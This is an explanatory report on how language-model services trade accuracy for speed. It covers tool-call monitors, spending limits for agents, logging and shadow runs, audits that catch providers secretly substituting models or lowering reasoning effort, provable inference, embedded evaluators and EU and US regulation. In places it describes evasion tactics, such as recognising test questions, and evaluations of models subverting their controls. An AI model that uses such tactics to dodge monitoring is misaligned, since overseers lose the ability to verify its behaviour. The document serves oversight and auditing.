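A hospital could put a separate monitor between a language model and its tools. Like the booking tool that would have blocked the flight to Tokyo, the monitor would apply rules written in advance. The hospital would not need to rewrite those rules when the provider updated the model, whereas a confidence threshold might need recalibrating.

The monitor should not rely on the model's account of the situation, just as a monitor in Uber's car could not have relied on the software's labels. If an agent mistakes the live payroll database for a test copy, the monitor can catch the error by checking the database's address, but not by relying on the agent's report. A second language model is only a partly independent monitor, since text crafted to mislead one model might also mislead the other.

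For most of what a language model does, no one can calculate a safe region. A car's speed and distance can be measured, and physics predicts where it will be a tenth of a second later. But no one can calculate how close an answer about ibuprofen is to causing a bleed, because that depends on the woman's kidneys, her other medicines and what she does after reading it. A language model also has no equivalent of the brakes, since refusing to answer may be best for her but terrible for a nurse whose patient is having a seizure. The system could pass the question to a person, but someone who approves hundreds of good answers in a row may stop reading them carefully, much as Uber's operator stopped watching the road.

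Some actions do have effects that a simple program can count. Suppose an agent pays a clinic's bills and the clinic is willing to risk at most $500 a day on payments it can't recover. Let S be the amount already paid today and p the next payment. The rule is:

make the payment if S + p ≤ $500; otherwise, hold it for a person to approve.

This meets the definition of a safe region. Holding a payment adds nothing to S, so the agent can't take the total above $500 on its own, however badly it reasons. The clinic could treat deletions similarly by letting the agent delete records only while a tested backup of them exists.

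Such a rule protects only against the actions it lists. An agent that can't use the payment tool might pay through a web browser, so the clinic would do better to have the bank enforce the limit. The rule also allows a $400 payment to the wrong supplier.

The list can also show where slow checking is worth the time. Suppose an agent takes 40 steps to finish a job, and only two are irreversible. A 30-second slow-path check before every step would add 20 minutes, but checking just those two would add one minute. The fast path could still make mistakes in the other 38 steps, but the clinic could undo them if somebody noticed.

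Deadlines could carry over too, provided that an answer is ready when time runs out, which a token cap doesn't guarantee. Gog and colleagues' system can run a fast and a slow version of a task side by side and use the fast result if the slow one is late. A hospital could do the same for its emergency department by showing the fast answer at the deadline, clearly marked as provisional, and replacing it if the slow version reaches a different conclusion. The hospital would pay for both answers, and a nurse might act on the first before it is replaced.

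## Recording and auditing changes of mode

Investigators could reconstruct the Tempe crash because Uber's car had recorded its software's labels, predictions and commands. A hospital that wants to know why its chatbot gave the woman on warfarin a quick answer needs a similar record. It has to make that record when the chatbot answers, because a month later the provider may have retrained the router or changed the default.

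### What a log has to contain

The table shows an invented log entry for her question.

| Item | Example | What an investigator learns |
|---|---|---|
| Model requested, model that answered | Automatic choice; small model | Which path she got |
| Effort level, reasoning tokens used | Low; 140 | How much the model thought |
| Confidence score, threshold | 84; 80 | How close the decision was |
| Version of the switching rule | Version 14, since 3 November | Whether the same rule still applies |
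| Reason | Load: threshold cut from 90 to 80 at 18:05 | Whether difficulty, load, a usage limit or safety decided the path |
| Who set the rule | Provider | Who can change it |
| Override | None | Whether a person stepped in |

Her answer scored 84, so the usual threshold of 90 would have sent her question to the slow path. She got the fast answer because she asked at a busy time. If the hospital had recorded only the name of the model, it might have spent weeks recalibrating the scorer, when the remedy was more servers or a separate threshold for questions about medicines.

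The log needs both the effort setting and the number of tokens used, because the setting alone may not show how much reasoning the model did. *ReasonLab* (2026), a study of multiple-choice questions, found that models at a medium setting used only 7% to 20% of the reasoning tokens they were allowed. Raising the allowance eightfold improved accuracy by 0.48 to 2.10 percentage points.

Current interfaces disclose only part of this information. Developers who use reasoning models from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic get a count of the reasoning tokens and at most a summary of the reasoning, according to *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025). Microsoft's router also names the model it chose, and Anthropic gives a stop reason when a safety check blocks a request. But in *Did You Get the Reasoning You Paid For?*, Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026) changed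 the effort level in requests in transit to four major providers, whose systems answered normally and did not report which level they had used. A hospital that runs its own router can log the score, the threshold and the version of the rule, but if the provider runs the router, the hospital generally has to ask the provider for them.

The company that writes the log may also save money when the AI uses the fast path. If it sends the hospital a copy of each entry with the answer, it can't quietly edit the log later. It could still write a false entry, and the hospital would need its own test to find out.

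### Shadow runs

Even a complete and accurate log can't show whether the fast path did any harm. It can show that questions about medicines got less thought in the evening than in the morning. But if the woman's quick answer didn't mention her kidneys, the log can't show whether a slow answer would have.

To find out, the hospital has to run the slow path as well. In a shadow run, after the fast path has answered a request, the system sends the same request and conversation down the slow path and keeps the result only for comparison. This doesn't delay the patient, who already has her answer. If the comparison reveals a dangerous mistake, the hospital may still have time to phone her.

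The hospital can't afford to do this for every request, so it takes a random sample. Suppose it makes 2,000 shadow runs and finds 20 fast answers with an error that the slow path avoided, a rate of 1%. With p as the rate and n as the number of runs, the margin of error at 95% confidence is

1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n) = 1.96 × √(0.01 × 0.99 / 2,000) = 0.0044,

or 0.44 percentage points. The true rate is therefore probably between 0.56% and 1.44%. If the chatbot gives 100,000 fast answers a month, between 560 and 1,440 of them contain an avoidable error. Halving the margin would take four times as many runs.

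If the hospital finds no such error, the formula gives a margin of zero, which is too small. The hospital can instead find the highest error rate that would still give a clean sample a 5% chance. If the rate were 0.1%, the chance of 3,000 clean runs would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%, so a clean sample of 3,000 puts the rate below about 0.1% at 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three, in which the upper limit after n clean runs is about 3 / n. To lower the limit to one in 10,000, the hospital would need 30,000 clean runs.

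Detecting a change in the error rate of fast answers is harder than estimating the rate itself. If a new version of the router raised the rate from 1% to 1.5%, the hospital would need about 7,700 shadow runs on each version to have an 80% chance of noticing. Meanwhile, at 100,000 fast answers a month, the new version would cause 500 extra errors monthly.

### Judging the differences

The two answers will almost always differ in wording, so somebody has to decide whether the difference matters. Neither experts nor machines always agree on this. For the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI had people check the factual judgements of an AI grader, and they agreed with it 75% of the time. Where they disagreed, OpenAI found that the grader tended to catch more errors than the people did. That is reassuring about the grader, but it also means a hospital can't simply treat one person's opinion as the truth.

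As with a filter for rare attacks, false alarms can outnumber the real errors. Suppose an AI judge catches 90% of the avoidable errors and wrongly reports one in 2% of the other pairs. With a true rate of 1%, it will report

0.9 × 1% + 0.02 × 99% = 2.88%,

nearly three times the true figure. That is about 58 pairs out of 2,000, of which only 18 contain a real error. A pharmacist can read all 58 and discard the false alarms. She should also read some of the pairs that the judge passed, to estimate how many errors it missed. Neither she nor the AI judge should know which answer came from which path, because either might expect the slow one to be better.

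Some of the 18 may have nothing to do with the mode. Language models pick their words partly at random, so a second fast answer might also have avoided the mistake. To check, the hospital can run the fast path again on the same requests. If the second fast answer avoids an error in 0.4% of cases and the slow answer does so in 1%, the slower mode accounts for only about 0.6 percentage points. The hospital should also count the cases where the fast path was right and the slow path was wrong, as happened on one of the seven questions on which ChatGPT's two modes differed in the British medical exam.

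A purely random sample mostly contains trivial questions. If 2% of fast answers are about medicines, only about 40 of the 2,000 shadow runs will be, and even a clean result on 40 would be compatible with an error rate of 7%. The hospital would do better to take 1,000 runs from questions about medicines and 1,000 from everything else. Say it finds 30 errors in the first group and 8 in the second. The rate for medicines is then 3%, give or take about one point. To get the overall rate, it has to weight each group by its share of the traffic:

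0.02 × 3% + 0.98 × 0.8% = 0.84%.

Simply pooling the two groups would give 1.9%, more than twice as high. The overall figure is a little less precise than one from a purely random sample, but the hospital learns much more about the questions where a wrong answer could hurt somebody.

At three cents each, 2,000 slow runs cost $60. If a pharmacist's time is worth $1 a minute and each pair takes three minutes to judge, reading all 2,000 pairs costs $6,000, while reading only the 58 that the AI judge picked out costs $174. Agents cost more to test because a shadow run has to use a copy of the system. If it used the real tools, it would pay the clinic's bills a second time.

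### Testing a service from outside

Hospitals often buy access to a model through a reseller and can't see the logs of the company that runs it. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) studies model substitution, in which a provider secretly uses a different model from the one it advertises and bills for. A dishonest provider can hide this by randomly mixing answers from the two models, or by recognising test questions and using the advertised model only for those. Substitution appears to be common among unofficial resellers. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) cites a study in which about 46% of such services failed an identity check. One sold as GPT-5 seemed to be the much smaller GLM-4-9B.

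If the model's weights are public, a tester can run a copy and use it to check a service's answers. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) sends the service 200 ordinary questions and scores each answer by how unlikely the genuine model would be to give it. Honest providers choose different settings, such as how much randomness to allow, and these shift all the scores together. The method first adjusts for that shift, then counts the answers that are still far more unlikely than they should be and flags the service if there are too many.

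The test's false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9% across 26 honest services. When the researchers replaced 10% of the answers with another model's, the test detected the replacement at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 setups, for less than 16 cents in fees. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) proposed an earlier method that ranks each answer among others from the tester's copy. Mei and colleagues adapted that method for comparison, and their version never detected a 10% replacement with the same number of requests.

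The previous release of the same model was the hardest substitute to detect. In one setup with answers of ordinary length, API-TAIL detected it at most 7% of the time, even when the older release wrote a quarter of the answers. Outsiders can't use the method on GPT-6 or Claude because they don't have the weights.

IRIS, a test by Zhang, Zhang and Qin, prompts a service for random digits or coin flips. Language models' answers are biased in ways that differ from model to model, so they identify the model if the tester has collected samples from the genuine one. When a service sent 30% of its requests to another model, and the two were different enough to tell apart, IRIS detected the substitution 85% of the time on average, with false alarms in 1.7% of cases. For known substitutes, it estimated the share of diverted requests to within four percentage points.

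A failed test doesn't prove fraud. In a live check, IRIS found differences in 14 of 15 pairs of providers selling the same model, because they had compressed it differently or run it on different software. Coin-flip prompts also can't test a router that chooses by content, since they show only where it sends coin-flip prompts.

### A lower effort level on the same model

These identity tests generally can't detect when a reseller lowers the effort level, because the right model still answers. Zhang, Zhang and Qin deliberately left effort out, arguing that a reseller that bills by the token gains nothing by reducing it. Zhang, Zhang and Liu reply that many resellers charge per request or by monthly subscription, so they profit from every reasoning token they avoid.

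The SWAP test sends a service the same puzzle twice in random order, once at the effort level the customer paid for and once at a lower one. If the reseller has reduced the paid request to the lower level, both answers come from the same process, and either is equally likely to be better. If the paid level is genuine, its answer should be better more often. A typical puzzle is to find a winning move in Nim, a game in which players take stones from heaps, and a program can check the answer.

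To decide when the evidence is strong enough, the tester imagines a gambler who starts with $1 and bets a fraction f of her money on the paid answer in every round. A win multiplies her money by 1 + f, a loss multiplies it by 1 − f, and a tie leaves it unchanged. Nobody knows the best f in advance, so SWAP averages the result over all fractions from 0 to 1. After s wins and l losses, the evidence is

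E = ∫₀¹ (1 + f)^s × (1 − f)^l df.

If the reseller is cheating, the game is fair and the gambler's expected wealth stays at $1, so the chance that the gambler ever reaches $20 is at most 5%. SWAP certifies the service when the gambler's wealth, E, reaches 20. Six wins without a loss bring E to 18.1 and a seventh brings it to 31.9, so seven pairs of requests can be enough. The 5% limit holds even though the tester checks E after every pair and stops as soon as it reaches 20.

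With a reseller that the researchers built, SWAP certified every honest service and 3.7% of the dishonest ones. Response time was a poor guide because a dishonest reseller could add a delay. Gemini 3 Flash took about 34 seconds at the level paid for and 8 seconds when the reseller secretly lowered the level, but an added delay could bring the time back up to 32 seconds. SWAP certified none of the services that added a delay.

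The researchers then ran 89 audits of seven commercial resellers, and six of the seven failed at least one. In nine audits, the reseller provided too little reasoning for the level paid for. In 11, the reseller seemed to give requests for low effort, or for no reasoning at all, more reasoning than requested. Customers who pay by the token pay for that extra reasoning. At one such reseller, a low-effort request cost about five times as much as at another that followed the instruction.

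SWAP could audit only 20 of the 27 models that the researchers tried. It failed on GPT-6 Astra because low and high effort either solved the puzzles equally well or both failed. An audit of Claude Fable 5.2 would have cost more than $10, because the researchers found a difference between effort levels only on a puzzle about arranging nine letters, which took about 11,000 reasoning tokens at low effort and 22,000 at high. A customer may not lose much on puzzles like these if the reseller lowers the effort level, but this may not hold for other kinds of work.

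Certification also doesn't guarantee that customers always get the level of effort they request. A reseller that replaced "max" with "high" would probably still beat the low-effort answers and pass. So would one that lowered the level for only a tenth of its customers' requests, or one that recognised the Nim puzzles and gave them full effort. Even an honest reseller passes on any change the provider makes to what its levels mean. Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy at low effort ranged from 71% to 87% on four dates about two weeks apart, on the same kind of puzzle with the same settings.

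### Proving which model ran

A provider can offer customers proof of its claims by, for example, running the model on processors that sign a statement of which software they have loaded. According to *Cryptographic proofs over inference*, published on the website of the technology company noze, this hardware attestation is available now, but on Nvidia's H100 processors it does not protect against sophisticated physical attacks. The customer therefore has to trust both the chipmaker and whoever has physical access to the machine.

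*TOPLOC* records small fingerprints of a model's internal calculations as it generates text. Another provider can later use them to check whether somebody changed the model or the prompt, using a fraction of the computation of the original run.

A cryptographic proof requires less trust. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, a prototype in which the provider commits to one model and then proves that this model produced each answer. According to Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), producing proofs for the 400-billion-parameter Llama 4 Maverick took about 72 times as much computing per processor as running the model, and 94 times under the heaviest load. The proof for a 1,024-token request was about 19 megabytes and took about 17 seconds to check.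 As recently as February, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) had described such proofs as thousands of times slower than ordinary use, citing work from 2024.

Proving an answer costs 72 times as much as generating it, so no provider will prove every answer to a question about back pain. Random checks would be affordable if the provider could produce a proof after sending the answer. If a hospital demanded proof for one answer in 1,000, the provider's computing costs would rise by about 7%. A provider that sent 100,000 answers a month would then face 100 checks. If it had substituted another model in 1% of those answers, it would have a 63% chance of failing at least one check that month.

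A proof of this kind shows which model answered, but not whether it was the right model for the question. If a router sends the woman's question to the small model, the provider can truthfully prove that the small model answered it. To cover the choice of model, the provider would also have to commit to a router and prove that the router made that choice. This might add little computation, because routers are small. The effort level is harder to prove. If it reaches the model as an instruction in its input, a proof that covers the input would cover it, but if a separate program cuts the reasoning short, that program needs its own proof.

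### What published safety tests cover

OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 describes the router but gives results mainly for the fast model and the thinking model separately. OpenAI did not repeat its safety tests on the "pro" setting, which runs several lines of thought in parallel, because it considered the thinking model's results a good enough guide. An appendix gives results for most of the smaller models, including the mini versions that took over when users reached a limit.

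Testing each model separately reveals little about how often the whole system makes errors. GPT-5's rate of major factual errors was 11.6% for the fast model and 4.8% for the thinking model. If the router sent 10% of questions to the thinking model, the overall rate would depend on which questions it sent. If it picked them at random, 10.9% of all answers would contain a major error. If it picked only questions that the fast model would get wrong and the thinking model would get right, the share would be 1.6%. In the worst case, each model would receive all the questions it gets wrong, and the share would be 16.4%. Readers can't tell from the published figures where the real system fell in this range, but OpenAI could have found out by testing the answers that users received.

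The gap has narrowed in one respect, since ChatGPT no longer switches modes automatically for most users. But OpenAI's safety tests at the lowest reasoning settings may not predict behaviour at higher ones. A test of the whole product would use ordinary free and paid accounts, at quiet and busy hours and after the account reaches its usage limit. OpenAI would have to repeat the test whenever it changed the switching rule.

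Outside testers have mostly examined things other than mode changes. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing*, they tested whether GPT-5 could work alone for long periods, deceive its overseers, plan laboratory work or carry out cyberattacks. That list does not mention the router. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) says that until recently, outsiders often tested only the finished model shortly before release. It argues that many risks depend as much on the procedures and controls around a model as on the model itself, and a switching rule is one of those controls.

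### Evaluators inside the companies

In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside evaluators work inside the companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR, a nonprofit that assesses advanced AI. The team's six members use Anthropic's equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). With this access, they could probably read the rules for choosing Claude's models and effort levels. So far they have had other priorities, and their November report covered how much AI speeds up Anthropic's own research.

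Auditors might also be unable to publish what they find. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, saying that it could help competitors. Thresholds and fallback rules reveal what a company spends on computing, and Anthropic considers that information commercially sensitive. METR can at least report that evidence was redacted and whether its conclusions depended on it.

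OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. Its statement *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), names four organisations whose first tasks concern alignment and safeguards during training and internal use. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run of one kind and test its monitoring. Goodfire will study models' internal workings. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes four months of work on whether models try to subvert the controls on them. None of these tasks covers how ChatGPT chooses a model or an effort level for a customer.

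Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has six weeks to review OpenAI's tests for deception and similar faults. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that the lab's access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Transluce can request more access, which OpenAI may refuse, and will publish its requests and OpenAI's refusals. It could therefore ask whether the tests cover the effort levels that customers get, and the public would at least learn whether OpenAI refused to answer.

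Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes a form of assessment for scheming models that would also suit switching rules well. The developer makes a specific safety claim, and evaluators try to verify or disprove it. OpenAI might claim, for example, that fewer than one in 1,000 fast answers about medicines contain a serious error that the slow path would have avoided. Evaluators could test this with 3,000 shadow runs if they planned to accept the claim only when they found no such error, or with about 4,750 if they planned to allow one. They would have to draw the sample themselves from real conversations, and could do the work on OpenAI's machines to protect users' privacy.

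## Who should hold the decision

An evaluator can test whether a switching rule works as claimed, but somebody first has to decide how many extra errors to accept for a faster answer. At the moment, the provider's engineers mostly make that decision. Cooper and colleagues argue that the public should have a say too.

### The argument for a public say

Cooper and colleagues describe the balance between accuracy and speed as a dial that designers can set anywhere along a range. The right setting depends on what the system is for and where it is running. In a self-driving car, the setting affects who gets hurt, yet the manufacturer's employees choose it, and to outsiders it looks like a software detail. Cooper and colleagues add that a company can pass off such a choice as trivial, or bury it in jargon, so that no official thinks to ask about it.

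Governments already balance reliability against speed elsewhere. American courts have speedy-trial rules, filing deadlines and statutes of limitations, which Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes called "a concession to the shortness of life". A federal judge can exclude relevant evidence if the danger of undue delay substantially outweighs its value, which is much the same comparison as in the basic rule. A judge can also issue a temporary order, called a preliminary injunction, if waiting for the full trial would cause irreparable harm.

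Regulators can act before a product is sold, as with drug trials, or mainly afterward, as with car recalls. Both approaches leave some uncertainty, so officials decide how much to accept.

Quarantine shows the harm that caution can do. During the SARS outbreak of the early 2000s, health authorities at the centres of the outbreak strictly quarantined anyone even remotely suspected of exposure. Critics later calculated that quarantining 66% fewer people would have had the same result, but at the time nobody knew how the disease spread or how deadly it was.

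A floor for questions about medicines would have a similar drawback. If a hospital sent 1,000 of them down the slow path, it would get about 24 more right answers, judging by the accuracy gap from the British medical exam. The other 976 people would wait 29 seconds with no benefit. The floor would still be worth having if a mistake were as serious as in the warfarin example.

Cooper and colleagues want computer scientists to build tools that show how a system trades accuracy for speed and, where possible, guarantee limits on its behaviour. At present, they write, engineers often adjust low-level settings by trial and error until the overall results look good. Their examples are networks of machines, such as cars that warn each other of a crash ahead, where it takes time for every machine to get the same information. With these tools, officials would see how much uncertainty remained at each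 balance of accuracy and speed, and could decide how much risk was tolerable without needing to understand the code.

Policymakers should treat the dial as something they can regulate. Before a system goes into use, they could rule out some positions. After an accident, they could compare the system's behaviour with what the earlier assessment allowed, to find out whether the risk was unforeseen or accepted. The tools would also help distinguish a bug from a deliberate choice, which is hard when everything happens within a fraction of a second. Without them, injured people would have to prove the manufacturer's responsibility themselves, and Cooper and colleagues think the imbalance of money and power would make lawsuits unworkable.

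The paper deliberately proposes no specific policies, so it supports public involvement more than any particular setting. Its argument also depends on officials using the tools well. An agency that was short of staff or too close to the industry might approve the manufacturers' own settings, adding only paperwork.

### From cars to chatbots and coding agents

Much of this applies to language models. Their effort levels and thresholds are adjustable and mostly hidden, and an injured user would struggle to prove that a setting caused the harm. If the woman on warfarin had a bleed after a quick answer, she would have to show that a slower answer would have warned her. Only the provider could be sure of rerunning her question with the same model and settings.

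A chatbot's user, however, usually bears most of the loss from its errors herself. Elaine Herzberg had not chosen to rely on Uber's software, but an adult who knows a chatbot's risks might reasonably accept a few more errors for a quicker answer. This is a reason to tell users about the choice before making it for them.

Chatbot mistakes are also harder to notice than crashes. The NTSB could investigate the Tempe crash because everyone knew someone had died. If a patient bleeds a week after reading a chatbot's advice, her doctor may never hear about the chatbot. Recalls work only when somebody notices the fault, so a chatbot regulator would also need random checks such as shadow runs.

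Time pressure is a weaker excuse for sacrificing reliability in a chatbot than in a self-driving car. A car has to act before it reaches an obstacle, so its designers must give up some accuracy. Most people asking a chatbot about back pain could wait half a minute, but the provider saves computing by giving them a quicker answer. The conflict of interest is therefore worse than in a car, where a slow decision can harm the company's own passenger.

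A regulator would find it hard to approve these systems before use, as it does drugs. A drug stays the same after approval, but OpenAI changed how ChatGPT divided quick and careful work at least six times between December 2025 and September 2026. The same product also answers questions about both films and drug doses, so there is no single setting to approve. A regulator could more easily require the company to test each change on serious tasks before releasing it and to keep the results for inspection.

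Coding agents are closer to cars because their mistakes can harm people who never used them. If an agent deletes a clinic's appointment records, the patients suffer, and they could not have checked its work. A pause before the deletion rarely hurts anyone. The argument for outside limits is therefore stronger for agents that can take irreversible actions than for ordinary conversation.

In the doctoral dissertation *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness*, Cooper (2024) again recommends using the trade-off to explain machine learning's capabilities and risks to policymakers. Its chapters on generative AI cover other subjects, including memorised training data and copyright.

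### What each party knows and stands to gain

Users have the strongest moral claim to decide when the loss is theirs. They know whether they are just curious or about to take a medicine, and they can judge the value of their time better than any company can. But most people keep the default, and they can't see the errors in a quick answer. Even experts can misjudge them. *Automatic Model Routing and Why I Want a Say* (Eisele, 2026) cites an earlier study in which people who used an AI assistant wrote less secure code but felt more confident about its security. The study used an older model and particular tasks, but it suggests that a user's satisfaction doesn't prove that an answer is good.

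Deployers know what the system is for and can test it on their own work. Microsoft now encourages customers of its router to compare cost and quality this way, and lets them steer individual requests. Michelin, the French tyre maker, ran its own tests on GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant whose Auto mode picks a model for each request. *Why we turned Copilot's Auto mode off by default* (Masseboeuf, 2026) describes sending Auto about 700 requests over three days and reading 644 routing records. Each record contained scores for how much reasoning, code, debugging and tool use the request seemed to need, but no score for how much damage a mistake could do.

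In September 2026 Michelin changed the default for new chats from Auto to GPT-5.6 Luna, one of the two cheapest models in the company's catalogue. A programmer with a hard problem now has to notice that it is hard and pick a stronger model. Michelin could make this change only because GitHub had begun that month to let businesses make any model the default. GitHub also keeps some control. According to its documentation, Auto uses GPT-5.3-Codex as a last resort even if the customer has not enabled that model, although this never happened in Masseboeuf's tests.

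A small clinic may have nobody who can spend three days on such tests. Deployers save money on quick answers too, and they may bear only a small part of the loss from a bad one, judging by Zellinger and Thomson's malpractice estimate.

Providers have much better evidence because they can compare fast and slow answers across millions of requests. They can also correct a mistake for everyone at once, as Anthropic did when it restored high effort in Claude Code. But a provider with subscribers on a flat fee saves money on every quick answer, and it controls most of the evidence about the harm. Competition limits this conflict of interest only where customers can tell good answers from bad ones, as the programmers using Claude Code could.

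The model can see the problem and adjust how much it reasons as it works, which a setting chosen in advance cannot do. However, it often misjudges how much reasoning it needs, and it can only guess what is at stake. The provider's interests also influence its judgement. If the provider penalised long reasoning during training, letting the model decide leaves much of the decision to the provider.

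Only a public authority can bind every company at once. If one provider alone adopted slower, more reliable answers to medical questions, it might lose impatient users to a less careful rival. A rule that applied to every provider would remove that disadvantage. An authority can also take into account the losses of people who are neither users nor customers.

Authorities are slow, however. The European Commission asked for technical standards on high-risk AI in May 2023, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, and the rest are still in development. A threshold written into a standard in 2023 would have applied to models that hardly anyone uses now. A limit on results, such as the earlier example of fewer than one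 serious avoidable error in 1,000 quick answers about medicines, would stay useful for longer.

### What European law requires

Four articles of the EU's AI Act are relevant to fast and slow modes, although the Act has no rule specifically about them. These articles apply only to AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk.

| Article | What it requires of a high-risk system | How it could apply to a change of mode |
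|---|---|---|
| 12 | It records events automatically | The log could show the model, the effort level and the reason for a switch |
| 13 | Deployers get clear instructions, including its limits and expected accuracy | The instructions could explain when the system changes mode |
| 14 | People can oversee it, override its output and stop it | The person overseeing it would need to know which mode was running |
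| 15 | It has an appropriate and consistent level of accuracy, which the provider declares | The declared figure depends on the mode tested |

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, adopted in July 2026, postponed these duties without rewording the four articles. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, credit scoring and the triage of emergency patients. For AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices, they apply from 2 August 2028. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the amendments "more cosmetic than real" and argues that the EU has only gained time. She objects that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, so she would be unlikely to welcome more rules about modes.

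A general chatbot that someone happens to ask about ibuprofen probably falls outside these four articles. A hospital chatbot built to advise on medicines would probably count as a medical device and have until August 2028 to comply. Under the amended rules, a high-risk system already on the market by the relevant date comes under the Act only after significant changes to its design, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The amendments do not settle whether a new threshold counts as a design change. A provider could call it an ordinary setting, while a regulator could argue that sending a third of medical questions to a weaker model changes how the system works.

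The European Union also narrowed its definition of "safety component", which helps determine whether a system is high-risk. The definition no longer includes AI used only for non-safety aspects of performance optimisation or service efficiency. A router's maker might claim that exemption, but the next paragraph of the law covers any AI system whose failure would endanger health and safety. That would seem to include a router that chose the model for drug doses, because a bad choice could injure someone.

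Another amendment could help a hospital that turns a general-purpose system into a high-risk one. It requires the original provider to tell the hospital about known limitations and failure modes, and to give it access for testing. A tendency to switch to a weaker model when the servers are full looks like such a limitation. However, the provider is exempt if it has clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one, and a cautious provider could put that in its standard terms.

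Companies that supply models for a high-risk system must also have a written agreement with the system's provider on what information and technical access they will give. The amendments allow fines for breaking either duty. The agreement would be a natural place for suppliers to promise notice before they change a default.

Public bodies must also assess the effects on fundamental rights before they first use most Annex III systems, as the law firm Taylor Wessing explained in a 2024 guide. They must describe the human oversight in the assessment and update it when something changes. If an emergency department's triage system began to use a faster mode, the hospital might have to revise its assessment.

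The person asking the question gets much less. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations* explain the AI disclosures that Article 50 has required since 2 August 2026. She must be able to tell that she is dealing with an AI system, but nobody has to tell her how carefully her answer was produced.

### Which mode an accuracy figure describes

According to the European Commission's summary in *Article 15*, the provider of a high-risk system must declare the system's accuracy in the instructions for use. But a system with two modes has at least two levels of accuracy, and a third for the mixture of modes that users get.

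Suppose a hospital's system performs as ChatGPT did on the British medical exam, with 97.2% of answers right on the slow path and 94.8% on the fast one. The system sends 60% of questions down the slow path on a quiet morning, but only 10% on a busy evening. If it picks those questions at random, its accuracy is about 96.2% in the morning and 95.0% in the evening. A provider that tested only the slow path could truthfully report a test result of 97.2%, but patients in the evening would get nearly 80% more wrong answers than that figure implies.

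The wording of *Article 13* counts against using the slow path's accuracy as the stated figure. It calls for the accuracy against which the system "has been tested and validated and which can be expected". The slow path's accuracy may have been tested and validated, but nobody can expect it when the server is busy. The article also requires information about known and foreseeable circumstances that may affect the expected accuracy, and a full server is surely one of those. Under a recital in the Act's explanatory preamble, providers should keep this information free of "misunderstandings or misleading statements", as quoted in Mishcon's *Recital 74*.

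The most useful declaration would give the accuracy of each mode on each kind of task, and the share of requests that each mode handles at quiet and busy times. If the provider gave only one figure for a kind of task, it should be for the least accurate mode that such a request can reach, because that is the only level every user can count on. This is an interpretation of the two articles, not settled law, as neither mentions modes. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) discusses the gap between the Act's legal terms and machine-learning research, and is meant to help those who write the standards and benchmarks. Until those are finished, providers will largely choose how to measure accuracy themselves.

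### American law

The United States has no general equivalent of these four articles. The Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, and many states have similar laws. A practice is deceptive if a statement or omission is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choice. A company that sold access to a strong model and secretly substituted a weak one would probably break that rule. The case against it would be weaker if a help page explained the switch, even if few customers had read the page.

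A practice is unfair if it causes substantial harm that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. Users can't easily avoid a switch they don't know about. But the provider would point to quicker answers and lower prices as benefits, and anyone challenging the practice would need evidence of the harm. Shadow runs could supply that evidence, but usually only the provider has the conversations needed to run them.

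Officials have more legal powers over vehicles. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration can set safety standards and recall defective cars, but, as Cooper and colleagues explain, it has little power to examine a design before the car is on the road. A standard could require a car to stop in time for a pedestrian and let engineers choose how to comply, including how the software divides its computing time. It would apply whether the car stopped late because of a deliberate one-second delay or a slow detector.

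### Automatic choice with a right to intervene

Many people don't want to choose a model for every request, but they still want some say in the choice. Eisele, a programmer who works on AI tools at IBM, likes automatic routing because it saves him routine decisions and stretches his budget. He also wants to see which model the router picks and influence that choice, especially when an investigation gets stuck. He judges a router by the total cost of reaching a change he can accept, since repeated corrections can use up the savings from a cheap model.

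Eisele's example is an invented online shop whose software creates duplicate orders after a timeout. Finding the setting that makes the software retry may be easy, but working out what happened after the order was saved is harder. Eisele wants a record of what the assistant read, which claims it checked and where it made an assumption. He could then decide whether to give it more information, ask for a stronger model or accept the work. This suits a programmer who knows the software. The woman on warfarin could not judge such a record, though the label "quick answer, other medicines not checked" might be enough to send her to a pharmacist.

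*One Size Does Not Fit All*, by Halpern, Boroujerdian and colleagues, describes Tolerance Tiers, a design that lets the caller attach an error tolerance and an objective, either a quicker response or a lower cost, to each request. A tolerance of 1% means that, over enough requests, the error rate should be less than 1% worse than that of the most accurate service available. Within that limit, the provider can combine a fast and a slow version however it likes.

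The researchers argue that the choice should belong to the caller, who knows more about what the application needs and bears the consequences. The design also makes the motive for the trade visible. If a hospital asks for speed and the provider uses the tolerance only to cut costs, the hospital can measure the response times and complain. A tolerance sets a checkable limit, unlike settings such as OpenRouter's scale of 0 to 10, which express a preference between cost and quality.

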